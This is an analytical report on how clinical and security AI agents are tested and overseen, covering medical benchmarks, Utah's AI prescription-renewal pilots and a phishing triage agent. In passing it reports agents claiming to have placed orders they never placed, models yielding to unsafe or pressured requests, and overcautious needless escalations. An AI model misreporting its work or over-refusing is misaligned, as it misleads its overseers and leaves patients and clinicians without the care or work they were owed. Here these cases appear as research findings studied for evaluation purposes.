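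Newer models have superseded GPT-4 and the two open models that the researchers compared with it. Llama-3 70B made only 39.1% of the necessary tool calls successfully, and Mixtral 8x7B made only 7.8%. A current model would probably miss fewer. The finding that a model does better with specialist tools is likely to hold for longer than these percentages.

### Tasks in a simulated health record

An agent at A2 or A3 must find the right data in a patient's record and prepare or place an order that the hospital's software will accept. Multiple-choice medical exams, the traditional test for medical AI, cannot measure these abilities.

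*MedAgentBench* (2025) introduced a simulated health record for testing clinical agents, with 100 patient profiles and over 700,000 entries. The profiles come from de-identified Stanford data, and two internal medicine physicians wrote the 300 tasks, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes a later version of the benchmark. The simulated record uses FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data, so agents send it the same kinds of requests they would send to a real records system.

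In one type of task, the agent must order potassium for a patient whose level is low. It requests the laboratory results, finds the latest potassium value and compares it with the threshold in its instructions. If the value is too low, the agent calculates a dose and sends a medication order with the right patient, drug and format. It has at most eight rounds of requests to complete the task. It can fail by using an old result, miscalculating the dose or sending an order that the system cannot read. Of these mistakes, a medical exam might have revealed only the miscalculated dose.

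In early 2025, *MedAgentBench* tested 12 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Most completed a useful share of the tasks, but results varied widely between task categories, and the paper concluded that the models were not ready to be highly reliable agents. Newer models have since superseded all 12, so this conclusion is now mainly of historical interest.

The second version of the benchmark changed the agent as well as the model. *Medmarks* describes clearer instructions, built-in tools for calculation and formatting, and a memory that adds a new instruction after each failure. A hospital might well want such a memory, since staff would correct a real agent too, but it makes a high score harder to interpret. *PhysicianBench* (2026) points out that the 300 tasks follow only ten templates. If an agent fails one potassium task, stores a correction and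 then passes the next, its score partly reflects practice on similar tasks.

An agent that completed all 300 tasks without a failure could still have a true failure rate of up to 1%, by the rule of thumb from the Penda trial. That limit applies only to work that resembles the ten templates, and a hospital ward produces many other kinds of request.

*PhysicianBench* is one of a newer group of tests that aim to be closer to real work. It inspects the record after the agent finishes, so it catches agents that report placing orders they never placed. The paper contrasts this with AgentEHR, a benchmark in which agents work through many steps of reasoning about diagnosis and treatment but do not create orders or referrals. A hospital choosing an agent to draft orders would learn more from a test that checks the orders.

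Inspecting the final record still misses some faults, such as when an agent reads a result in the wrong patient's chart but happens to place the right order. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites an experiment by Klang and colleagues in which six models made 1.2 million calls to health record tools and frequently failed to detect mismatched patient identities. A benchmark in which every instruction names the right patient would not reveal this problem.

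### Obedience to unsafe instructions

Most tests assume that the person giving the instruction is right. In a hospital, a tired or hurried staff member may ask for something unsafe, and an agent that follows instructions well may carry out the request.

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested this in a study published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. They gave 20 language models 601 cases, 501 of them variations on 50 invented scenarios and 100 from a database of real hospital records, Market Business News reports. In some cases, they told the model to skip recommended follow-up blood tests to reduce workload, according to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*. They sometimes presented the request as urgent or as an order from a supervisor. The model then chose one of four actions, including complying, keeping the recommended tests or asking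 a clinician for help.

Without a safety reminder, 16.6% of the choices were potentially harmful. A short reminder to verify or escalate requests that conflicted with safety lowered the rate to 10.1% and helped 19 of the 20 models. The reminder is easy to add to an agent's instructions, so there is little reason to leave it out. But a 10% rate would still be far too high for an agent that acts alone.

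The researchers say that these percentages do not predict how often an agent would cause harm in a hospital. Every case contained an unsafe request, but most requests on a ward are reasonable. Severity also varied, since a skipped blood test may matter for one patient and not for another. On the other hand, the test gave the models a list that included the safe options, whereas a working agent would have to ask for help without that prompt.

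The study tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A hospital that buys a product built on another model cannot assume that the same rates apply, even if that model is newer and more capable. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) found that a model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it resisted pressure from patients. It tested 20 models in 1,875 simulated emergency visits, in which a patient pressed for a scan or drug that medical guidance advised against. Some models never gave in and others always did. Overall, models gave in to 38.8% of requests for imaging and 25.0% of requests for opioids. The type of persuasion made little difference.

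An agent can also be too cautious. One that escalated every instruction would score perfectly on a test that counts only harmful choices, but it would leave clinicians with all the work and needless questions to answer. *ClinAuth*, a benchmark for models working in a medical hierarchy, therefore tests for needless intervention as well as silence when someone makes a harmful decision. A safety reminder that halves the number of harmful silences but doubles the number of needless interventions may not be an improvement.

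### What an average score hides

The Mount Sinai researchers ran each combination of case and instructions ten times. For 80.4% of the combinations, the model gave the same category of answer every time. For the rest, it changed its answer, sometimes from safe to potentially harmful, although nothing about the patient had changed. A single run of such a case could therefore give either result.

An average score says nothing about this kind of variation. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of attempts. The first has a 10% chance of failing on any attempt with any patient. The second always succeeds with nine types of patient and always fails with a tenth, equally common type. If each agent tries the same case five times, the results differ sharply:

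| | Random failures | Same patients always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Cases with five successes out of five | 59% | 90% |
| Cases with at least one success out of five | 99.999% | 90% |

The 59% is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, which is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. When failures cluster in the same cases, long runs of success become more common, but some patients get a wrong answer every time.

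The two patterns need different safeguards. Running an agent several times and escalating any disagreement catches many random failures, but it misses cases the agent always gets wrong, because the runs will agree. A second agent built on the same model may well give the same wrong answer. Consistent failures are easier to find in testing, though, and once a hospital knows about one, it can stop using the agent for those patients.

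The Mount Sinai results suggest that harmful answers were partly random but mostly clustered. If every answer had had the same independent 10.1% chance of being harmful, all ten answers would have been safe in only about 34% of groups (0.899^10), or about 16% at the higher rate of 16.6%, and all ten would almost never have been harmful. In fact at least 80% of groups were consistent, so the harmful answers must have been concentrated in particular models and cases. The other groups, up to a fifth of the total, are the reason to repeat each test. Even ten runs may be too few, because a fault that occurs in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of not appearing in any of them. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing such a fault at least once.

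Similar arithmetic applies to the steps within one task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake in 82% of cases (0.99^20). If the mistakes all fall in the same few cases, perhaps those with the messiest records, up to 99% of cases are free of mistakes. If no case contains more than one mistake, the figure falls to 80%. Independence is therefore close to the worst assumption, and a buyer who knows only the score per step can reasonably plan for about 80%.

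An agent can make a mistake and still complete the task correctly, because it may notice that an order was rejected and fix it. A mistake can also make later steps wrong even when each looks correct on its own. In the atrial fibrillation example, an agent that relies on the eight-month-old kidney test could look up the right guideline, apply the dosing rule correctly and send a valid order for the wrong dose. A test that awards a point for each step would give this agent a high score. Hospitals should ask vendors for the share of whole tasks that end correctly, the results of repeated runs and a description of the failures.

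### The Epic Sepsis Model and testing in the hospital

Even a thorough test can mislead if the test site is unlike the hospital that will use the system. The standard cautionary example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which is a prediction model rather than an agent. It estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from data in the health record and alerts staff when the risk is high. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. American hospitals adopted the model widely, often without checking how well it worked on their own patients.

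In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside validation in which the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across hospitals for the area under the curve, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the model's performance ranged from useless to fairly good depending on the hospital.

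This may be partly because the first version applied the same fixed formula everywhere, even though hospitals treat different patients, record vital signs at different intervals and do not all define sepsis in the same way. The evaluation method also matters, because many validations use each patient's highest score during the stay, which can credit the model for a warning that came too late to help.

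Epic released a second version in November 2022. It learns from each hospital's own data and uses an international consensus definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). It seems considerably better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92.

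Local testing was still necessary after local training, however. Performance varied considerably between the four systems, and staff received a great many alerts, most of them false. Even a good model can produce mostly false alerts because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model catches 24 of them but wrongly flags 10% of the other patients. Staff then receive 24 true alerts and 97 false ones, so only about one alert in five is right. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model itself, plan how staff will handle false alerts and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

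As with the first version, vendors of agents built on language models typically supply the same model to every customer. But the record layout, available drugs, local procedures and agent's permissions differ between hospitals. An agent that handles potassium orders well in a simulated Stanford record may fail in a hospital that stores potassium results under another name.

A hospital can find many such problems by running the agent silently on its own recent patients, as Penda did with AI Consult in its comparison group. Clinicians who have not seen the agent's output should decide what the right action was, and the hospital should count missed cases and false alarms separately. It should repeat the test when something changes. UA.News reports that the Mount Sinai researchers recommend automated safety tests before a system enters clinical work and again after each model update. A vendor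 can replace an agent's model without changing anything clinicians see, so the contract should require the vendor to notify the hospital.

Silent testing works better for a system that only gives advice than for an agent that acts. If the agent orders a new kidney test during silent testing, nobody carries out the order, so the hospital cannot learn what the agent would have done after seeing the result. Silent testing also cannot show whether clinicians would have followed good advice or caught bad advice, which was the main difficulty at Penda. Learning these things requires live use, at first with few patients and with a clinician approving every action.

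## AI prescribing in Utah: supervision reduced in stages

Utah's AI prescribing pilots start with a physician approving everything the AI proposes, then drop the approval in stages. In the first pilot, software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Neither state nor federal law technically allows software to do this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah has waived the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

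The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, runs the pilots with the state's Division of Professional Licensing. A pilot lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice or end it at any time. Each prescribing pilot starts at A2 on the autonomy scale and reaches A3 when the AI can send a prescription to a pharmacy before a physician has reviewed it. Utah has had to decide publicly how much evidence to require for that step.

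### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the state and Doctronic signed it in October 2025. Renewals began that December at $4 each, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Suppose a patient takes apixaban, an anticoagulant, for atrial fibrillation, and the prescription is about to run out.

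1. The software tells the patient that they are dealing with generative AI, how it will use their data and how to complain to the state. The patient has to acknowledge this before going on.
2. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification service and confirms that they are in Utah.
3. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Image recognition reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient. If this fails, the software turns the request down and gives an email address for technical support.
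4. The software queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of patients' prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
5. The software asks why the patient takes apixaban, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. It also asks whether the patient has had the blood tests that the drug calls for.
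6. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.
7. In the first phase, a physician reviews the recommendation. An approved renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy with a notice that an AI produced it, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The software may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, counts 192 drugs on the original list, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A patient can renew each drug only a limited number of times before seeing a clinician. The software must escalate a case that falls outside the guidelines, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication from the drug. The patient can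 also ask for a human at any point.

A licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, even in the later phases, when that physician may not have seen the case. Under the agreement, the state will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber. Patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

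### The terms of each stage

The agreement sets out three phases of review:

- **Phase one:** for the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal decision before it reaches the pharmacy.
- **Phase two:** for the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals itself and physicians review every decision afterwards.
- **Phase three:** physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses escalated cases every quarter and the whole system once a year.

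Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the AI would handle that class autonomously. That report omits the 1,000 retrospective reviews, and the count in the signed agreement was 250 patients in total. The state has since revised the terms. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a group of medications can now advance only after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the office must still approve the move.

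The revision improves on the original terms, under which the first 250 patients might nearly all have taken statins or blood pressure tablets. The AI could then have renewed anticoagulants on its own after handling only a few under supervision. The drug list has at least nine classes, so if the new groups follow those classes, phase one now requires at least 2,250 prescriptions.

The Doctronic agreement names the measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. This lets the office weigh how serious the disagreements are instead of relying on one percentage, but nobody outside the office can tell in advance what result would keep the pilot from moving to the next phase.

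In phase one, a physician must approve every renewal. On its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* page, Doctronic tells patients that a physician does not need to approve each renewal, which is how the later phases work.

### Legion Health, Nolla Health and the newer pilots

Later agreements do contain pass marks. Under Legion Health's, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to a briefing from the Utah Department of Commerce. The software renews psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as SSRI antidepressants, but may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must escalate at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

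Nolla Health's software has more authority, because since October 2026 it may issue a patient's first prescription. It scores acne from photographs of the face, asks about medical history and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The pilot covers adults with mild to moderate acne. It excludes pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems, and Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. Holland & Knight reports that to advance, the AI needs at least 95% agreement and must not miss any "hard stop", a case it must send to a physician because the patient does not qualify for the drug.

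| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing drugs for chronic conditions | Renewing psychiatric maintenance drugs | Starting and renewing acne creams and gels |
| Review before issue | First 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, by two physicians |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
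| Later sampling | 5% to 10% a month | Random sample each month | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
| Latest known stage | Phase one | Unclear | Phase one at launch in October 2026 |

In May, the state published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. Doctronic was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described them. The pilot's original term ended in October 2026. The office has to decide whether it can continue, and it is unclear whether the office has done so. August AI and Expect Fitness, the company behind the pelvic floor exercise pilot, also start with full review and need written approval to relax it.

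Nolla's lower pass mark is defensible. Diagnosing acne and choosing a drug is harder than renewing a drug that a clinician has already chosen, but a wrong cream usually causes redness or peeling, which stops when the patient stops using it. A wrong decision about an antidepressant or an anticoagulant can do much more damage.

Small samples make every pass mark less strict than it looks. Legion's first threshold allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. If physicians would agree with the AI on 97% of requests in the long run, the AI still has about a 13% chance of passing by luck. A system with a true agreement rate of 99% has about an 11% chance of failing. Nolla can pass with five disagreements in 100 patients, and a system with a true agreement rate of 92% would pass that test about 18% of the time.

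The rule on missed hard stops is stricter in principle, but its value depends on how many of the 100 patients should trigger one. If ten should and the AI catches all ten, it could still miss as many as a quarter of such cases in the long run. A better test would deliberately add cases that require hard stops, using actors or invented records.

### What the early Doctronic data show

In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, TechTarget reported. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. Reviewers considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

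| AI's decision | Requests | First reviewer's view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | Agreed with 655, disagreed with 65 |
| Escalate | 280 | 87 overly cautious, 193 not |

If the reviewers were right, the AI made two kinds of mistake. It escalated about 87 requests that it could have renewed, and it recommended 65 renewals that a physician would not have approved as they stood. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, calls the system's overcaution good. A needless escalation is certainly safer than a wrong renewal, but it does not protect the patients in the other 65 cases. In phase two, those 65 renewals would have reached a pharmacy before anyone questioned them.

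Needless escalation makes patients wait longer and takes up some of the physician time that the pilot is supposed to save. The office writes its agreements to keep companies from gaining by escalating less, but this is difficult in practice because each escalation takes up the time of a physician whom the company pays.

### Why the second review raises the agreement rate

Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure of 97%. When the first physician disagreed with the AI, a second one reviewed the case, and the 97% counts every case in which either physician agreed with the AI. This procedure can raise the agreement rate but can never lower it:

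combined rate = A + (1 − A) × s

Here A is the first reviewer's agreement rate, and s is the share of disagreements in which the second reviewer sides with the AI. With A at 91%, a combined rate of 97% means the second reviewer sided with the AI in about two thirds of the disagreements. A second reviewer who decided by coin toss would have raised the combined rate to 95.5%.

The missing piece is what a second reviewer would have said about the 91% on which the first reviewer and the AI agreed. Suppose that the second reviewer had looked at every case and had also agreed with the AI 91% of the time. For 100 renewals, the results would then be:

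| | Second agrees with AI | Second disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agrees with AI | 85 | 6 | 91 |
| First disagrees | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

At least one physician agrees with the AI in 97 cases, but both agree in only 85. The agreement rate for the same recommendations is therefore 97%, 91% or 85%, depending on how agreement is counted. Getting a second opinion when a physician disagrees with the AI is a sensible way to decide what to do for a patient. As a measure of the AI, however, it is biased in the software's favor, because the second physician reviews only the first physician's objections and not the approvals.

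In this example, the two physicians agree with each other in 88 cases (85 plus 3), slightly less often than either agrees with the AI. That would make 91% a good result, since no system can agree with everyone when physicians differ among themselves. If physicians agreed with each other 99% of the time, 91% would be a poor result, so an agreement rate means little without this human-to-human baseline. The state claims in its slides that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, but it gives no figures. Measuring the baseline properly requires two physicians to judge the same random sample of requests without seeing the AI's answer or each other's.

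Even with a matching baseline, the AI's mistakes could cluster in patients with a particular combination of drugs, while physicians' mistakes vary from one physician to another.

The data probably make the AI look better than it is, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and could already see the recommendation they were judging. The CORA experiment found that seeing a recommendation can sway physicians. The 91% figure would fall short of the pass marks in both the later Legion and Nolla agreements, while the 97% figure would meet only Nolla's.

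### Disagreement is not harm

Doctronic grades each disagreement between a physician and the AI on a published scale of medical risk. A single agreement rate would count a physician who would have renewed a drug for 30 days instead of 90 the same as one who disagreed because the patient was bleeding. After about three months, the reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. A third-party report on adversarial testing identified potential vulnerabilities, which the office thinks are unlikely to affect typical users.

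These grades are more informative than the agreement rate, and the state was right to ask for them. But they come from the company and cover only the cases where somebody noticed a problem. A decision can also cause harm when everyone agrees on it. If the AI does not know that the apixaban patient's kidneys have deteriorated, and the reviewing physician sees only the AI's interview and the Surescripts record, they will probably agree on a renewal that is wrong. Adding reviewers with the same information would raise the agreement rate but would not make the patient safer.

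Doctronic also emphasizes a study of 500 urgent care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The study found no clinical hallucinations (invented medical facts). However, the leading diagnosis matched in only 81% of cases, which suggests that the criteria for matching plans were fairly lenient. Two of the company's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care patients differ from people renewing long-term drugs.

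### How many clean cases are enough

The rule of thumb from the Penda trial limits what a clean record can show, and it follows from a short calculation. If the AI seriously harms a proportion p of patients, and one case does not affect another, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

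For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, known as the rule of three. By this rule, the 500 consultations without a hallucination are compatible with one in every 170 cases. For serious harm, the numbers in the pilots give these limits:

| Cases with no serious harm | True rate could be as high as | Serious harms per 100,000 prescriptions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, phase one) | 3% | 3,000 |
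| 250 (Doctronic, phase one) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, phases one and two) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rates are probably far lower, but counting harms in the pilots cannot show this. Showing that serious harm affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients takes about 30,000 cases without serious harm, 24 times as many as in the first two phases of the original Doctronic agreement. One serious harm among them would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in 10,000.

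The limit of 0.24% is also too low for the AI alone. In phase one, a physician stops bad renewals before they reach patients, so 250 patients without harm are evidence about the AI and the physician together. Only the 1,000 patients in phase two receive the AI's decisions without a physician screening them first, and if none of them is seriously harmed, the limit is 0.3%. To learn about the AI alone from phase one, the state would have to count the recommendations that would have caused serious harm if nobody had stopped them.

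A clean record also means little unless someone would notice the harm. The agreement requires Doctronic to report adverse outcomes it learns of, but a patient who bleeds while taking apixaban will go to an emergency department, where staff have no particular reason to tell Doctronic. The agreement provides for an annual review of clinical outcomes, but not for follow-up calls like those in the Penda trial.

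Supervising 30,000 cases would be slow and expensive, so a regulator needs evidence that accumulates faster. Independent physicians could grade and count potentially serious mistakes, which are more common than injuries. A company can also run its system on old cases. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla tested more than 10,000 before launch, according to its chief medical adviser. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla puts its system's agreement with doctors in internal tests at over 96%. If these were the same tests, the AI and the doctors may have disagreed in nearly 400 cases. Knowing how many of those disagreements could have hurt someone would be more useful than knowing the agreement rate.

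Phase three has a different weakness, which is that a small random sample can miss an uncommon fault. If Doctronic renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and a software update causes a fault in ten of them, a random 5% sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of the ten, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. Physicians would do better to review a larger share of the anticoagulant renewals and a smaller share of those for allergy tablets, and to go back to reviewing every case for a while after each update.

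### The dispute over patient records

The patient taking apixaban tells the AI whether they have had a kidney test, but the AI does not have the result unless it can access their medical record. Surescripts can show which drugs the patient has been getting, but it does not reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses or a specialist's advice to stop the drug. Critics of the pilot want renewal to require access to full records.

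The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers three options:

- **A:** Doctronic may renew a prescription only if it can retrieve the patient's record, or if the patient agrees to a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician.
- **B:** Doctronic must recommend one of these on the first or second visit, but a patient who declines still gets the renewal, and Doctronic records the reason.
- **C:** nothing changes.

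The office recommends B. It points out that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule would exclude many of the people the pilot might help most. It also argues that ordinary renewals often involve little information. A covering clinician may look only briefly at each request in a queue, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. A patient who cannot get a renewal may stop taking the drug, which raises the risk of a stroke for someone with atrial fibrillation.

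The memorandum acknowledges a weakness in this comparison: an emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. The office also accepts that missing information matters most in the care of chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's pilot covers. Comparing the system with a rushed clinician who has a long queue is realistic, but it doesn't set a high standard.

Its main reply to the critics is that the drug list already leaves out the drugs for which a full record matters most. The list does not support this claim. It includes metformin and statins, which the memorandum gives as examples of drugs for which kidney or liver tests are relevant. It also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests.

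The same memorandum proposes stricter rules for several drugs. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned operations, and refer the case to a physician if any answer was yes. These patients would also need a physician's visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These rules are effectively a version of option A for the riskier drugs, which makes more sense than a single rule for both vitamin tablets and anticoagulants. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and has since removed it along with the headache drug butalbital.

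### The Medical Licensing Board and the outside evaluators

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, urged the state in a letter of 20 April to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed. They objected that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight, and complained that the board had learned of the agreement with Doctronic only after it was made.

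The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It said a physician was reviewing every refill, medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and the office received monthly reports and could cancel the pilot. It also invited the board to examine the agreement and escalation data. In a statement to Fierce Healthcare (*Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*), Doctronic also stressed physician oversight of every prescription in the first phase. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz had claimed in January that the AI was "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

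The state's answer is a good one for phase one, because stopping the pilot then would have ended evidence collection at its safest stage. It does not address the board's concern about phases two and three, in which the AI acts first.

The American College of Physicians shares that concern. It says renewals are often more complex than they look, and a refill request can be when a doctor notices that a patient's condition is getting worse. It opposes letting an AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. The office's point about hurried clinicians partly answers this, because many renewals already go through without that kind of attention. But a system that makes renewals quicker could remove some of the remaining chances for a doctor to notice a problem. The pilot could measure this by checking how often physicians reviewing phase-one cases find a new problem that the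 AI missed. After three months, the office had no robust evidence of benefits and had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

Utah has since brought in more outsiders. The licensing board now has a working group on AI that discusses proposals with the office. Nolla met the board before its pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee reviews of its prescriptions. The office's *Clinical AI Advisory Network*, a group of physicians, researchers and lawyers, reviews proposals for clinical appropriateness and suggests safeguards, but the office alone decides whether a pilot goes ahead. Several members work for Intermountain Health or the University of Utah. Both institutions have signed agreements to test their own AI tools, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), so those members should stay out of decisions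 about their employers' pilots.

Third-party evaluators will also vet new proposals, and the office has started an independent check of Doctronic's reported data. The main doubts concern which cases got a second review and what the reviewers could see, so confirming the company's arithmetic would add little. An evaluator could resolve much of the uncertainty by having two physicians from outside Doctronic separately judge a few hundred randomly chosen requests, including those on which the AI and the first reviewer agreed. The physicians would see the patient's full record but not the AI's answer, and would grade how serious any mistake was.

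## AI agents that sort security alerts

Many security teams already have more alerts than they can read, so they could not review every case the way a physician reviews every prescription renewal in the first phase of Utah's pilots. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners (SOC stands for security operations centre). The median organisation received about 100 alerts a day, and a few very large ones raised the mean to nearly 1,000. A thorough investigation took 75 minutes on average. Organisations left an average of 28% of their alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved serious.

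Other surveys give higher figures. Microsoft's *The Agentic SOC* (2026) puts the uninvestigated share at 42%, and TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a survey that found it was more than half. Kohgadai works for Prophet Security, and Crogl paid for the survey that TechSpective describes. Both companies sell AI to security teams, as Microsoft does, so all three have a reason to make the backlog look large. Even if the share is only 28%, though, an alert would often go uninvestigated without a triage agent.

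### How Microsoft's triage agent works

Microsoft built its Phishing Triage Agent to deal with emails that employees report as suspicious. It has since renamed it the Security Alert Triage Agent and extended it, in preview, to some alerts about cloud systems and user accounts. Microsoft's documentation describes what happens to a reported email:

1. An employee reports the email in Outlook, which creates an alert. The agent starts automatically and assigns the alert to itself.
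2. It examines the email's content and sender, along with related security data.
3. If it decides that the email is harmless, it marks the alert as a false positive and closes it. If it decides that the email is malicious, it marks the alert as a true positive and leaves the incident open for an analyst.
4. It records an explanation and a diagram of its steps, which analysts can open.

The agent therefore works at two autonomy levels. A "malicious" verdict is A1 because it is advice to an analyst, while closing an alert is A3 because nobody approves the particular case. The documentation describes only these two verdicts, so the agent has to put an unclear email into one group or the other.

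To sort email alerts, the agent needs permission to read messages and security data and to manage alerts. These permissions don't let it isolate a machine or disable an account, so the worst it can do with them is close an alert about a real attack. Microsoft recommends giving the agent its own identity with no further permissions. A customer can instead connect an existing user account, but the agent then gets all of that account's permissions.

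Analysts can correct a verdict and write down why, but the agent learns from this only if the analyst chooses to teach it. The agent then turns the reason into a general lesson, shows it to the analyst and checks it for conflicts with earlier feedback. Once the analyst saves the lesson, the agent uses it as evidence when it judges similar emails. One of Microsoft's examples of good feedback is that emails from benefits providers must come from a particular address, while feedback such as "Contractor emails look different from usual" is too vague. An administrator can reject a bad lesson later, but only if somebody notices it. If an analyst teaches the agent to trust a file-sharing service and an attacker then uses that service, the agent may close the resulting alerts without an analyst seeing them.

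### A trial with planted mistakes

The most detailed evidence about this agent comes from Microsoft itself. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 security analysts from outside the company each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Of these analysts, 52 worked without the agent and 56 saw its verdicts and explanations. The other 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first, but did not know that an AI had ordered them. Analysts earned more for speed and accuracy.

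The agent had judged all 93 emails in the pool correctly, so Bono added false verdicts to study how analysts handled mistakes. Every queue included one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. Analysts who saw the verdicts knew in advance that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were right.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong, with the agent | Analysts wrong, without it |
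|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted mistake) | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (planted mistake) | 46% | 17% |

Analysts trusted the agent's "not malicious" verdicts far more than its "malicious" ones. A false "malicious" verdict made little difference to their answers, but when the agent cleared a malicious email, they missed it nearly three times as often as analysts working without the agent. This is automation bias, which also appeared in the trials with physicians, and here it affected the verdicts for which a mistake is most dangerous.

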